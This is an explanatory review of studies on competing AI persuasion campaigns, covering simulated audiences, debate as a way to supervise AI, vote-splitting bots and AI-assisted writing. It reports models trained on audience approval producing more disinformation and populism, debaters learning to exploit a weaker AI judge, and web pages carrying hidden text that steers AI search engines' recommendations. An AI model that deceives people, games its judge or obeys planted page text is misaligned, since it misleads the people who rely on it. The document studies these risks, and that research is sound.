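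The errors also varied by model. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 only about 33%, although people had accepted exactly half. Depending on the model used, a researcher might conclude that rival campaigns can move almost anyone or that they aren't worth the money.

The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Their judgments also favored replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more impressed by new material. A simulation could therefore underestimate a campaign that relies on emotion. The eight models' judgments matched each other more closely than they matched people's, so repeating an experiment with a second model may reproduce an error that both share.

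*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded discussions among 2,788 Americans in groups of four, covering 107 topics. It then gave language models the participants' backgrounds and opening opinions and had them hold the same discussions. The AI groups moved towards agreement much more than the human groups did. Training the models on human conversations reduced the difference but did not remove it.

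This casts doubt on the loss of diversity that Nasim and Fay found without campaigns, since AI characters might converge where people would keep disagreeing. The further loss they found with campaigns is harder to dismiss because it comes from comparing otherwise identical runs. It could still be larger than it would be among people if the characters are easier to persuade. Nasim and Fay present their findings as facts about artificial populations, not human ones.

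In standard theories of opinion, people move towards an average of the views around them, so a group can't end up outside the range where it began. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents using some families of models do end up outside that range. A simulated audience could therefore become more extreme than any of its members were at the start, even without a campaign influencing it.

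Effects may also last unrealistically long in simulations. On the three claims that Nasim and Fay chart in most detail, the campaigns' effects did not fade during the eight quiet rounds. In the chatbot experiments with real voters, only about a third of the shift remained weeks later. The comparison is rough because a round doesn't correspond to any fixed number of days. Fading matters because a campaign whose gains never fade has less need to keep sending messages.

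Comparisons with field experiments are mixed. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites research in which the raw output of language models recovered 39% of the effect found in real headline tests, and research in which simulated readers overstated the effect of rewriting a headline. These results suggest that the error isn't always in the same direction, which makes it harder to correct for.

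A more favourable example is *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), which simulated a voter turnout experiment based on an earlier one with real people. Messages that showed users their friends' participation raised turnout more than messages that only gave information, and the effect spread to friends who hadn't received a message. The simulation left out offline contact and everyday distractions. The original experiment is also well known, so the models might have learned its result during training and repeated it instead of predicting it.

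Larger simulations don't solve these problems. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can run an influence campaign among up to 100,000 simulated agents and compare the result with a matching run without the campaign. More agents reduce the effects of chance, but they don't correct a bias that all the agents share. Olejnik and colleagues say their measure does not estimate real-world persuasion.

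Simulated audiences are more useful for questions that don't depend on the exact size of an effect. Researchers can use them to find a loophole in a scoring rule, or to show that a study without a no-campaign comparison would credit the wrong side. In Capture the Narrative, real people chose the tactics, so the switch to spam is evidence about how human operators respond to incentives, even if the 4,000 simulated citizens who read the posts didn't react as real people would.

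## Whether competition rewards truth or falsehood

A campaign that can test many versions of an agent will keep the one that persuades the most people. Whether this makes the agent more honest depends on what those people reward. In some experiments that selected AI persuaders for success, the persuaders' claims became less accurate, while in others audiences became better informed. Much of the difference seems to come from whether an opponent can reply.

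### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The election version had five steps:

1. The model read a congressional candidate's biography and wrote two short statements for that candidate. Its instructions were to be compelling but stay faithful to the biography.
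2. Twenty simulated voters, all run by GPT-4o mini, read the statements as if they came from two rival candidates, explained their reactions and voted.
3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the statement with more votes. In a version called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments.
4. The trained model and the original each wrote statements for new candidates, and the voters chose between them.
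5. GPT-4o checked the statements for disinformation and populist language.

El and Zou's summary reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the two figures come from different models. The trained Llama model won 54.9% of the votes against its original version. Qwen's disinformation rose from 5.70% of statements to 6.97%, a relative increase of 22.3%.

The table shows each model's text feedback gains next to its honesty figures. GPT-4o flagged sales pitches for misrepresentation and the other messages for disinformation.

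| | Share won against original | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The largest increase in the summary, 188.6% more disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. With 1,024 test articles, the number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49, too large an increase to put down to chance. Llama's election figures correspond to about 52 flagged statements before training and 66 after. If the two sets were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. On social media, Llama became more popular while GPT-4o flagged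 fewer of its posts.

The disinformation check was also narrow, because GPT-4o looked only for numbers that weren't in the source text. It flagged a post that put a bombing's death toll at 80 when the article reported at least 78. It would also have flagged a correct number that the model writing the post drew from elsewhere, and it would have missed an invented endorsement.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won, usually by larger margins, but the average rise in election disinformation disappeared. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaign statements still increased. So there is better evidence that training on popularity makes campaign messages more populist than that it makes them less factual.

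Some of the gains carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices. El and Zou didn't test the campaign statements on people.

In the study, voters chose which of two texts they preferred. The writers could not reply to each other, and the voters never saw the biography, so a writer could invent details without risk of being caught.

### More claims and more errors

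*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, December 2025) describes a far larger study with real people. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one percentage point.

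The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most, then used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. A campaign with little money could therefore use this method to choose its agent's replies.

About 81% of claims were accurate, but the methods that increased persuasion usually reduced accuracy. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Picking the most persuasive replies lowered the open models' accuracy by only about two percentage points.

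The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. A typical conversation therefore included about five accurate claims and one inaccurate one, while a conversation with the most persuasive agents included about 15 accurate claims and between six and seven inaccurate ones. People who talked to the most persuasive agents may have learned more true things and also more false things.

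The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A better explanation is that persuasion depends on the number of claims, and a model pushed to make many claims gets more of them wrong. A campaign could then remove its agent's false claims without losing many votes, provided the agent had enough true ones to replace them. But checking claims takes effort, and a campaign gains nothing from it if its audience can't tell true claims from false ones.

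The evidence suggests that audiences mostly can't tell when a persuader is making false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Accuracy varied widely between models, though, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. AI persuaders can therefore be accurate, but their operators need a reason to want accuracy other than its effect on the audience.

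More experience with an agent doesn't solve this problem by itself. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, those figures were 38% and 48%. Voters seldom get such prompt feedback on a campaign's claims.

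### What changes when an opponent can reply

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, studied the same kind of selection with an opponent present, to learn how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A judge answered a question about a science fiction story without reading it. In some sessions, two AI debaters who had the story argued for different answers. In others, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Software marked quotations that matched the text as verified.

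Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after hearing one adviser. People who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time.

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the AI speakers were, for example by having one model write up to 16 versions of an argument and another pick the one it rated most convincing. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, more persuasive lone advisers led to more wrong answers, while more persuasive pairs of debaters led to more right ones. Stronger selection helped debaters more when they were defending the correct answer, but it helped lone advisers more when they were defending the wrong one.

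| | Opponent replies | Verified quotations | Audience's task | Result of more persuasive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **El and Zou** | No | No | Choose a preferred message | Usually more flagged messages |
| ***The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*** | No | No | Rate agreement with a policy | Usually less accurate claims |
| **Khan and colleagues, one adviser** | No | Yes | Choose the correct answer | Judge less accurate |
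| **Khan and colleagues, two debaters** | Yes | Yes | Choose the correct answer | Judge more accurate |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison. The judge, stories and quotation software were the same in both, so the opponent made the difference. The experiment measured whether the judge got closer to the truth. It doesn't show that debaters became more honest, because one of each pair had to defend a wrong answer however skilled it was.

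Verified quotations probably mattered too. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### Debates about disputed facts

Later experiments used real-world questions on which judges already had opinions. Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates made people more accurate, as described earlier, and also gave them a better sense of when they were right. When people with mainstream views still held a wrong answer after a session with one adviser, their confidence in it had grown by 20 points on average, twice as much as after a debate. People sceptical of mainstream views were more accurate with two debaters than with one adviser, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

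In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technical subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce.

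The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the judges in the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 judges being right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had guessed by tossing a coin, there would have been about a one in eleven chance of at least 53 being right. The debates corrected some false beliefs, but the evidence that they left people better informed than guessers is weak. Carro and colleagues also combined several judges' answers by majority vote, and these groups did a little better, with accuracy rising from 43.1% to 62.5%.

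Debate also doesn't guarantee truth when the debaters know nothing that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges in that situation did no better overall than if they had answered the question themselves. They also describe an experiment that trained debaters to win over a weaker AI judge on mathematical problems. The judge became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit its weaknesses.

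### How far campaigns resemble these debates

The researchers in these experiments had the judges read both sides. The theorems in which competing persuaders reveal the truth similarly assume that the audience hears from all of them, as did Nasim and Fay's simulation. Opinion shifts in that simulation tracked the evidence for a claim, partly because the agents often wouldn't argue the false side. But a voter who texts with one campaign's agent may never see the other campaign's reply.

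An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent can use an accurate claim that wins over 5 of every 100 readers, or an exaggerated one that wins over 8. The rival has no good answer to the accurate claim but publishes a correction of the exaggerated one. Readers who see the correction aren't won over, and the campaign loses 4 existing supporters for every 100 of them. If q is the share of readers who see it, the exaggeration gains

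8(1 − q) − 4q = 8 − 12q

supporters per 100 readers. This is more than 5 only if q is below one quarter. An agent that keeps whatever works would therefore settle on the accurate claim if 30% of readers see corrections, and on the exaggeration if 20% do. Its operator need not care about honesty in either case.

Khan et al. and Carro et al. also protected the judges by giving both debaters the same number of words and having them write each round at the same time. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that when debaters speak one after the other, judges favour the second. On a social platform, no one limits how much each side writes, and either agent can take the last word by posting again. That gives both sides another reason to keep posting, as in the contest model.

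In the same experiments, models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If a model's beliefs are mostly accurate, this would give the side with the facts a small advantage. However, in direct comparisons, evaluators tended to give higher ratings to arguments that went against the model's beliefs.

The judges also had to find a correct answer, whereas El and Zou's simulated voters, like real ones, only had to say whom they would support. Checking a disputed statistic brings a voter little personal benefit, because the voter can sensibly choose a candidate for unrelated reasons and one vote almost never decides an election.

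In the invented example, a platform that shows corrections on the posts themselves, as Community Notes does, would help by raising q.

### Rival attempts to sway AI search answers

An AI search engine reads several competing pages and writes one answer, which many people may then rely on. Page owners can write text that influences the language model behind that answer without giving readers any better reason to agree. The setting otherwise looks good for honest competition, because the pages nearly always present more than one side.

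Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, built web pages for invented products and added text to some of them to sway the models behind two commercial search services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. Before the text was added, Bing recommended two comparable cameras every time. Afterwards, the camera whose page had the added text was 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as the other. In a test against real cameras from established brands, the added text raised the rate at which Bing recommended the invented ones from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real ones.

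The researchers then had four products compete and varied how many of their pages carried manipulative text. A seller with an honest page could get more recommendations by adding such text, no matter how many rivals had already done so. But as more pages added it, recommendations fell for all of them, eventually below the level they had when no page was manipulative. Nestaas and colleagues call this a form of the prisoner's dilemma.

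In the basic contest model, the prize stays the same size, but here the contest shrinks it because the search engine recommends fewer products. When several pages tried to sway Claude 3 Opus, one of the models behind Perplexity, it often declined to recommend anything. In a similar test with news services, it either went back to a neutral service that drew on many outlets or chose none.

Readers may be better off with several rival manipulators than with only one. A single manipulated page can produce a confident recommendation for the wrong product, but when several pages are manipulated, the result can be no recommendation at all. Readers then lose a useful answer, though some of them avoid a false belief. A family asking which party's tax plan would cost them less, for example, might have gotten an accurate answer instead of a refusal if neither party had interfered.

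The experiment used invented products, and the researchers told the search engines which website to look at. Microsoft said at the time that it was adding protections. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the results don't show what rivals would settle on across the open web. It also cites a benchmark in which the gains from non-deceptive rewriting for AI search shrank as more sources did it.

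*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when such rewriting continues. An AI model ranked competing documents, software identified the features that the winners shared, and another model rewrote some of the losers to match. The rewriting model was told to preserve facts, so the simulation did not directly repeat the earlier manipulation test.

After 20 rounds, a document's resemblance to a winner predicted its quality less well in all six subject areas, including debate topics. For general web questions, the correlation between the two fell from 0.20 to 0.10. When Gao and colleagues instead rewrote documents towards randomly chosen features, the correlation fell less or not at all in the three areas they tested.

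Quality did not fall in every case, and it rose for retail. Final answers to general web questions covered about 15 percentage points less of a checklist of relevant points, but those on debate topics covered about three percentage points more. Competition for the ranking therefore weakened the reward for quality but did not always lower quality.

Better detection may not remove the incentive to manipulate. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models manipulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between rivals and finds that capping its success rate does little to discourage it. One plausible reason is that a cap also weakens the retaliation that deters rivals.

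*Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) proposes that search engines penalise suspected manipulation and also reward pages for factual content that their sources support. Two rival campaigns would then compete to supply well-sourced facts, as supporters of competing advocacy hope. Each would still choose only the facts that helped its own side, so readers would depend on the search engine to include both sets in the same answer.

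## Whether the public can still read opinion and reach decisions

Even if rival AI agents made only true claims, they could obscure how many people hold each view, because readers and officials judge opinion partly by the number of posts and comments. This matters most for decisions that need broad agreement, because people often compromise only when they expect the other side to win.

### How evenly matched bots hide a majority

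Suppose a town is arguing online about a new rail line. Let p be the share of residents' posts that support it, b the share of all posts that come from bots, and s the share of the bots' posts that support it. A reader who can't tell residents from bots sees support of

(1 − b)p + bs

Suppose 60% of residents' posts are in favour. If bots write 60% of all posts and their posts are evenly divided, a reader sees 54% in favour (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5). Bots wrote about 60% of the content in Capture the Narrative, the simulated election described earlier.

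Bots split evenly between two sides shrink the majority's lead without reversing it, and a smaller lead takes more evidence to detect. To be reasonably sure (by the usual 95% standard) that support was above half, a reader would need about 92 randomly chosen posts without bots and about 596 with them.

A patient reader could get through 596 posts, but reading more doesn't help if nobody knows how the bots are divided. If the share of bots in favour, s, could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, then visible support of 54% could mean real support anywhere from 45% to 75%, so residents might narrowly oppose the line or favour it by three to one.

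If bots write a share b of posts, each percentage point of error in estimating how the bots' posts split causes b/(1 − b) points of error in the estimate of public opinion. That is a quarter of a point when bots write 20% of posts, 1.5 points when they write 60%, and nine points when they write 90%. Nearly 18 million of the 22 million net neutrality comments were fake, which makes the multiplier about 4.5. An official who misjudged the split among the fake comments by five points would have misjudged the split among the real ones by more than 20.

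A well-run poll can measure opinion despite the bots, because it contacts a sample of real people instead of counting posts. Pollsters constantly ask about national campaigns but may never ask about a town's rail line or an air district's furnace rules, so evenly matched bots probably obscure opinion more in small disputes than in large ones.

### When real people sound more certain than they are

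Even if every bot were deleted, posts that real people wrote with AI help would remain. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version from the person's notes, full paragraph or rating of the issue. Participants could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

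About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. The AI-assisted versions made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales, but slightly less angry. They also made writers seem more alike on most measures, which resembles the loss of diversity in simulated populations. Apparent confidence rose most, by about 18 points, for writers whose own paragraphs sounded unusually unsure. It rose by fewer than three points for those who already sounded very sure.

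A reader who counted these posts might identify the majority view correctly and still underestimate how many people were unsure. The average shift in extremity is small, but it affects honest posts, so no bot detector would remove it.

Most writers said they didn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme. Warning them that it might had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred the AI version. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the distortion. Röttger and colleagues reduced it by training another model to choose among several drafts, but writers liked the results less.

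### A voting game with bots on both sides

The best-known experiment on bots and group decisions predates language models. In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Nature, 2019), Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues had 2,520 people play an online voting game. Each game had two parties of 12 players. For four minutes, players could change their votes while watching a poll of how a few other players currently intended to vote.

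A party won if it ended with more than 60% of the vote, or at least 15 of the 24 votes. Each member of the winning party earned 2, and each member of the losing party earned 0.5. If neither party passed 60%, the game was deadlocked and nobody earned anything. Even a united party therefore needed three votes from the other side, and a player whose party was losing earned more by giving in than by blocking a decision.

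MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters* reports that players in a voting game nearly always voted for their own party if the poll suggested that it could win or that the game was heading for deadlock. If the poll suggested that the other party would win, about half of them switched.

Some games included zealot bots, automated players that support one side whatever the others do. In other games, the researchers changed only whose intentions each player could see. The table shows the favoured party's vote share, or the share of one of the two parties where neither was favoured.

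| | Average vote share | Games that reached a decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Balanced polls, no bots** | 48% | 55% |
| **Polls arranged to favour one party, no bots** | 57% | 45% |
| **Bots on one side** | 53% | 18% |
| **Players in both parties mostly see their own side, no bots** | 51% | 15% |
| **Bots on both sides** | 50% | 0% |

Every game with bots on both sides ended in deadlock. There were at least 20 such games, which is too few to show that a decision was impossible. Even if one in ten such games ended in a decision, 20 deadlocks in a row would happen about 12% of the time. But a model that Stewart and colleagues had fitted to the games without bots also predicted decisions in only about 1% of cases.

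The polls help explain why. Suppose a player sees the intentions of three people from each party. If one of the player's allies switches, the poll shows the other party ahead four votes to two, or 67%, which gives the player a reason to switch as well. If all three allies are bots, the poll can never show the other party with more than three of the six votes, however close the rest of the group is to agreement.

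Much of the damage doesn't require bots. When players in both parties mostly saw their own side, the share of games that ended in a decision fell from 55% to 15%. A platform that shows people mainly posts they agree with might have a similar effect, as might two campaigns whose agents talk mostly to their own supporters.

Stewart and colleagues describe a dilemma in which each party gains by distorting what voters see, but both lose if both do it. The payoffs support this for arranged polls but not for bots. With balanced polls and no bots, players averaged about 0.69 per game. Even if the party with bots had won every game that reached a decision, its members would have averaged only 0.36. The same calculation gives up to 0.90 for arranged polls.

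These averages are rough because there were so few games. The party with bots got a larger share of the vote, but it didn't win significantly more often than its opponent. A party therefore had a clear reason to use these bots if it mainly wanted to stop the other party, but not if it wanted to pass a policy.

### How much of the deadlock comes from the 60% rule

A simple majority rule would have prevented most of these deadlocks, because with two options and an odd number of voters, one side always gets more than half. Most elections are closer to simple majority rule than to the game's rule, which resembles the US Senate's requirement of 60 of 100 votes to end debate on most bills. But when bots on both sides keep the vote close to 50–50, a simple majority would produce a winner by a vote or two, and the result would be weak evidence of which policy had broader support.

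The bots also had votes in the game, unlike a campaign's agents in an election. Those votes alone did not force a deadlock. If one side had six bots, as in the one-sided games, the other could still win 18 of the 24 votes, or 75%. Under the 60% rule, one side would need ten bots that never switch to make the threshold unreachable for the other. With fewer, deadlock depends on how the remaining people vote, and so partly on what they see.

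*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) examines a model with no voting threshold, in which people repeatedly copy a randomly chosen neighbour, except for a few zealots who never change their opinion. A small number of zealots on each side permanently prevents unanimity. Each side's average support equals its share of the zealots, so a side with three of the four zealots averages 75%.

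However, unanimity is much harder to reach than a 60% majority. In a large population where anyone can copy anyone, the model implies that one zealot on each side makes every split equally likely in the long run, so one side or the other would be above 60% about 80% of the time. This falls to about 37% with ten zealots on each side and about 4% with 50. In this model, a few stubborn accounts wouldn't usually block a 60% decision, but a large group on each side would.

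Engle and Morsky (2024), in *The dynamics of strategic voting*, simulated 350 voters who could copy their neighbours' strategies, including zealotry, which meant always voting for their own party. The group tended towards either broad agreement or gridlock, depending on which strategies were common at the start. Gridlock was more likely when the parties were evenly matched. When one party was much larger, some zealotry helped the group agree, and moderate echo chambers could help too.

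The echo chamber result differs from what happened with people in the voting game. It is weaker evidence about human behaviour because it comes from a simulation and depends on how the simulated voters learn. Unlike bots, the simulation's zealots could also stop being zealots if a neighbour's approach seemed to work better.

An AI agent could be more flexible than the bots in either study. A campaign that needed votes from the other side might tell its agents to express doubts or offer a compromise. Stewart and colleagues tested only bots that never gave way, so their results apply best to campaigns that want to appear unwilling to compromise.

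### Majorities that a rival can reverse

A country can also reach decisions easily but keep reversing them. In Nadav Kunievsky's model, *Polarization by Design*, rival elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. The elite in power can pay to change public opinion, but needs the support of at least half the public to carry out its policy.

An elite gains H if it gets the policy it wants. Changing the views of a share x of the public costs it kx², so converting most of the country costs far more than winning over a few undecided people. When persuasion gets cheaper, k falls.

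Suppose one elite leaves office with a share p of the public behind its policy, where p is above one half. To reverse the policy, its rival needs to bring support down only to one half, at a cost of k(p − ½)². The rival will do this if the cost is below H. In a game with only two periods, a majority is therefore safe once it reaches

½ + √(H/k)

The table shows what this means when H is 1.

| Cost of persuasion (k) | Smallest safe majority |
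|---|---|
| **100** | 60% |
| **25** | 70% |
| **10** | 82% |
| **4** | 100% |
| **Below 4** | None |

At first, cheaper persuasion gives an elite a reason to build a larger majority. Suppose k is 10, the elite has an even chance of wanting the same policy next period, and it values next period's gains at 90% of today's. A safe majority is then worth 0.45 to it. If 70% of the public already agrees, raising that to 82% costs about 0.14, so the elite pays for it. If only 55% agrees, reaching 82% costs about 0.71, so the elite leaves opinion where it is. Its rival can then reverse the policy later.

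Once k falls below 4, even unanimous support can't protect a policy, so an elite has no reason to build a large majority to protect it.

Kunievsky studied numerically what happens when the elites alternate in power for a long time. When persuasion is expensive, neither elite finds it worth changing opinion across large ranges, so a fairly united public can stay united. Opinion moves towards an even split when persuasion is cheap, because neither elite can prevent the other from reversing its policies, and both therefore prefer a public that they can tip either way at little cost. These results come from particular settings of the model and aren't a general proof.

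Polarization in this model means how evenly opinion is split, not how hostile people are. A town split 50–50 over a rail line is as polarized as possible even if everyone stays friendly, while a town where 95% of people despise the other 5% is hardly polarized at all.

The elite in power can always act here when opinion is evenly split, so cheap persuasion doesn't block decisions. But it may make policies last only until power changes hands, which a business deciding whether to build near the planned railway might find nearly as bad as deadlock.

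The model assumes that only the elite in power can persuade people, whereas rival campaigns usually run at the same time. It also assumes that enough money will change anyone's mind. Kalla and Broockman's field experiments suggest that late in a general election, the cost of persuasion, k, was very high for human campaigners. Nobody has measured k for AI agents competing over several years.

### Whether suspicion spreads to genuine posts

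Learning what AI can do may make people doubt accurate information. In an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (*Echoes of Doubt*, 2025) showed some participants short videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can make political disinformation or art. These viewers then judged more news items to be false but were no better at telling false news from real news. The videos gave no advice on how to spot a fake, so teaching that includes such advice might work better.

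People who become more suspicious may keep reading the news. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung in early 2025, involving 17,199 readers. Some readers took a quiz that asked them to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and they got only 28% of the answers right. Others answered questions about where news photographs came from.

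Readers who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation and slightly less trusting of every news source they rated. Their trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 3. Yet they visited its site about 2.5% more over the next few days, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues suggest that a reliable newspaper becomes more valuable when other sources get worse faster.

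About 94% of the readers were already subscribers, and only heavy readers visited more. A follow-up survey of different readers in February 2026 found that the quiz no longer raised concern about misinformation, perhaps because people had already heard the warning.

This is better news for established newspapers than for shared debate, because it fits Schroeder and colleagues' prediction that ordinary participants will lose their audience to well-known names.

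Experiments that label individual messages as AI-written give mixed results:

- *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment with genuine, human-written Airbnb profiles. People trusted hosts less when a label said that they had used an AI writing assistant.
- The same paper cites a larger experiment in which an AI label made no significant difference to how credible people found either AI-generated misinformation or human-written content.
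- *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* also found no difference in trust between messages disclosed as human-written, messages disclosed as AI-assisted and messages with no disclosure.
- *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing AI use reduced trust.

Part of the disagreement may arise because distrust appears mainly where people think some messages are AI-written and others aren't, an explanation *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also takes from earlier research. If so, suspicion should do the most harm in a forum that contains both residents and campaign agents.

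Although labelling text as AI-assisted can reduce trust in its writer, the text itself may increase it. When Röttger and colleagues showed people the writing without saying how it was produced, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more. A resident who writes alone could then sound less polished than a neighbour who used AI and still face the same general suspicion of having used it.

### Whether people stop taking part

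Few experiments have measured whether suspicion drives people out of public discussion, but *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close. The researchers put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had an AI tool that could answer questions, suggest replies, start conversations or comment on drafts.

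Participants suspected about 14% of the others of using AI in groups without AI tools, and 38% to 44% in groups with them. People with any of the tools wrote longer comments, and those who could chat with the AI or use its suggested replies said such help would make them more willing to join online discussions. But comments drew more dislikes in every group with AI tools, and participants in the groups with the chat tool or conversation starters also rated comments as less informative and lower in quality.

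AI made the discussion longer but less pleasant to read. The experiment can't show how much of the drop in pleasantness came from suspicion and how much from worse comments. It also lasted only about half an hour, too short to show whether people would leave an unpleasant forum, which might take weeks.

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, isolated the effect of believing that a partner is a bot. In their two experiments, 4,171 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told some participants that their first partner was a human and others that it was a bot. The partner was always a simple computer program, so its behaviour was the same in both cases.

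Participants then played with a new partner who really was human. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating with this person were about half as high if they had been told that their earlier partner was a bot. People also cooperated more if the earlier partner had copied their moves, rewarding cooperation and punishing selfishness, than if it had acted at random.

This is strong evidence that treating a partner as a machine can carry over to how people treat someone else. But the participants were told their partner was a bot, while users of a social platform usually have to guess. The game also involved money rather than political argument. Still, if two campaigns run agents that ignore every reply, people could plausibly learn that being fair to a stranger online is a waste of effort.

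In interviews for *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool for online mental health support, participants worried that people would doubt every comment once they knew such a tool existed. One feared that people seeking help would think nobody had read their posts. These are predictions from a few people about a setting where sincerity matters unusually much. They don't show how large the effect is, but they are a reason to measure it in other settings.

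Other results give less reason to expect people to withdraw. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that warning labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe or share them, but had no significant effect on whether they said they would comment or reply. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that added missing arguments to ten-minute group discussions of AI in healthcare. The bot broadened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI.

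That bot wasn't arguing for a side, as a campaign's agent would, which probably made people more willing to welcome it. None of these experiments put two opposed campaigns in the same discussion, so they can't show whether a second campaign would double people's suspicion or add little to it.

### Politicians who dismiss true reports as fake

A politician can benefit from widespread fakery without making any fakes. If voters know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught in a real scandal can say that the evidence is fake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend.

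Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* describes experiments in which Americans learned about real political scandals. In one, 44% of people who read about a scandal said they would not support the politician. That share was only 32% to 34% among people who also read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. Even supporters of the opposing party were susceptible. But such claims mostly failed when people had seen the scandal on video.

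A more recent experiment suggests that genuine video may not always protect against false denials. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 German-speaking participants, mostly students, genuine footage of an American state politician slurring a speech. They asked participants to imagine seeing it online with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

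The politicians who lied scored 4.1 to 4.4 out of 7 for leadership, compared with about 3.0 for those who apologised. People who read the lie were also more likely to think the video was manipulated, but that belief accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership scores. Part of the rest may be what politicians lose by admitting the offence. Every group read a statement, so the experiment can't separate this loss from what politicians gain by lying.

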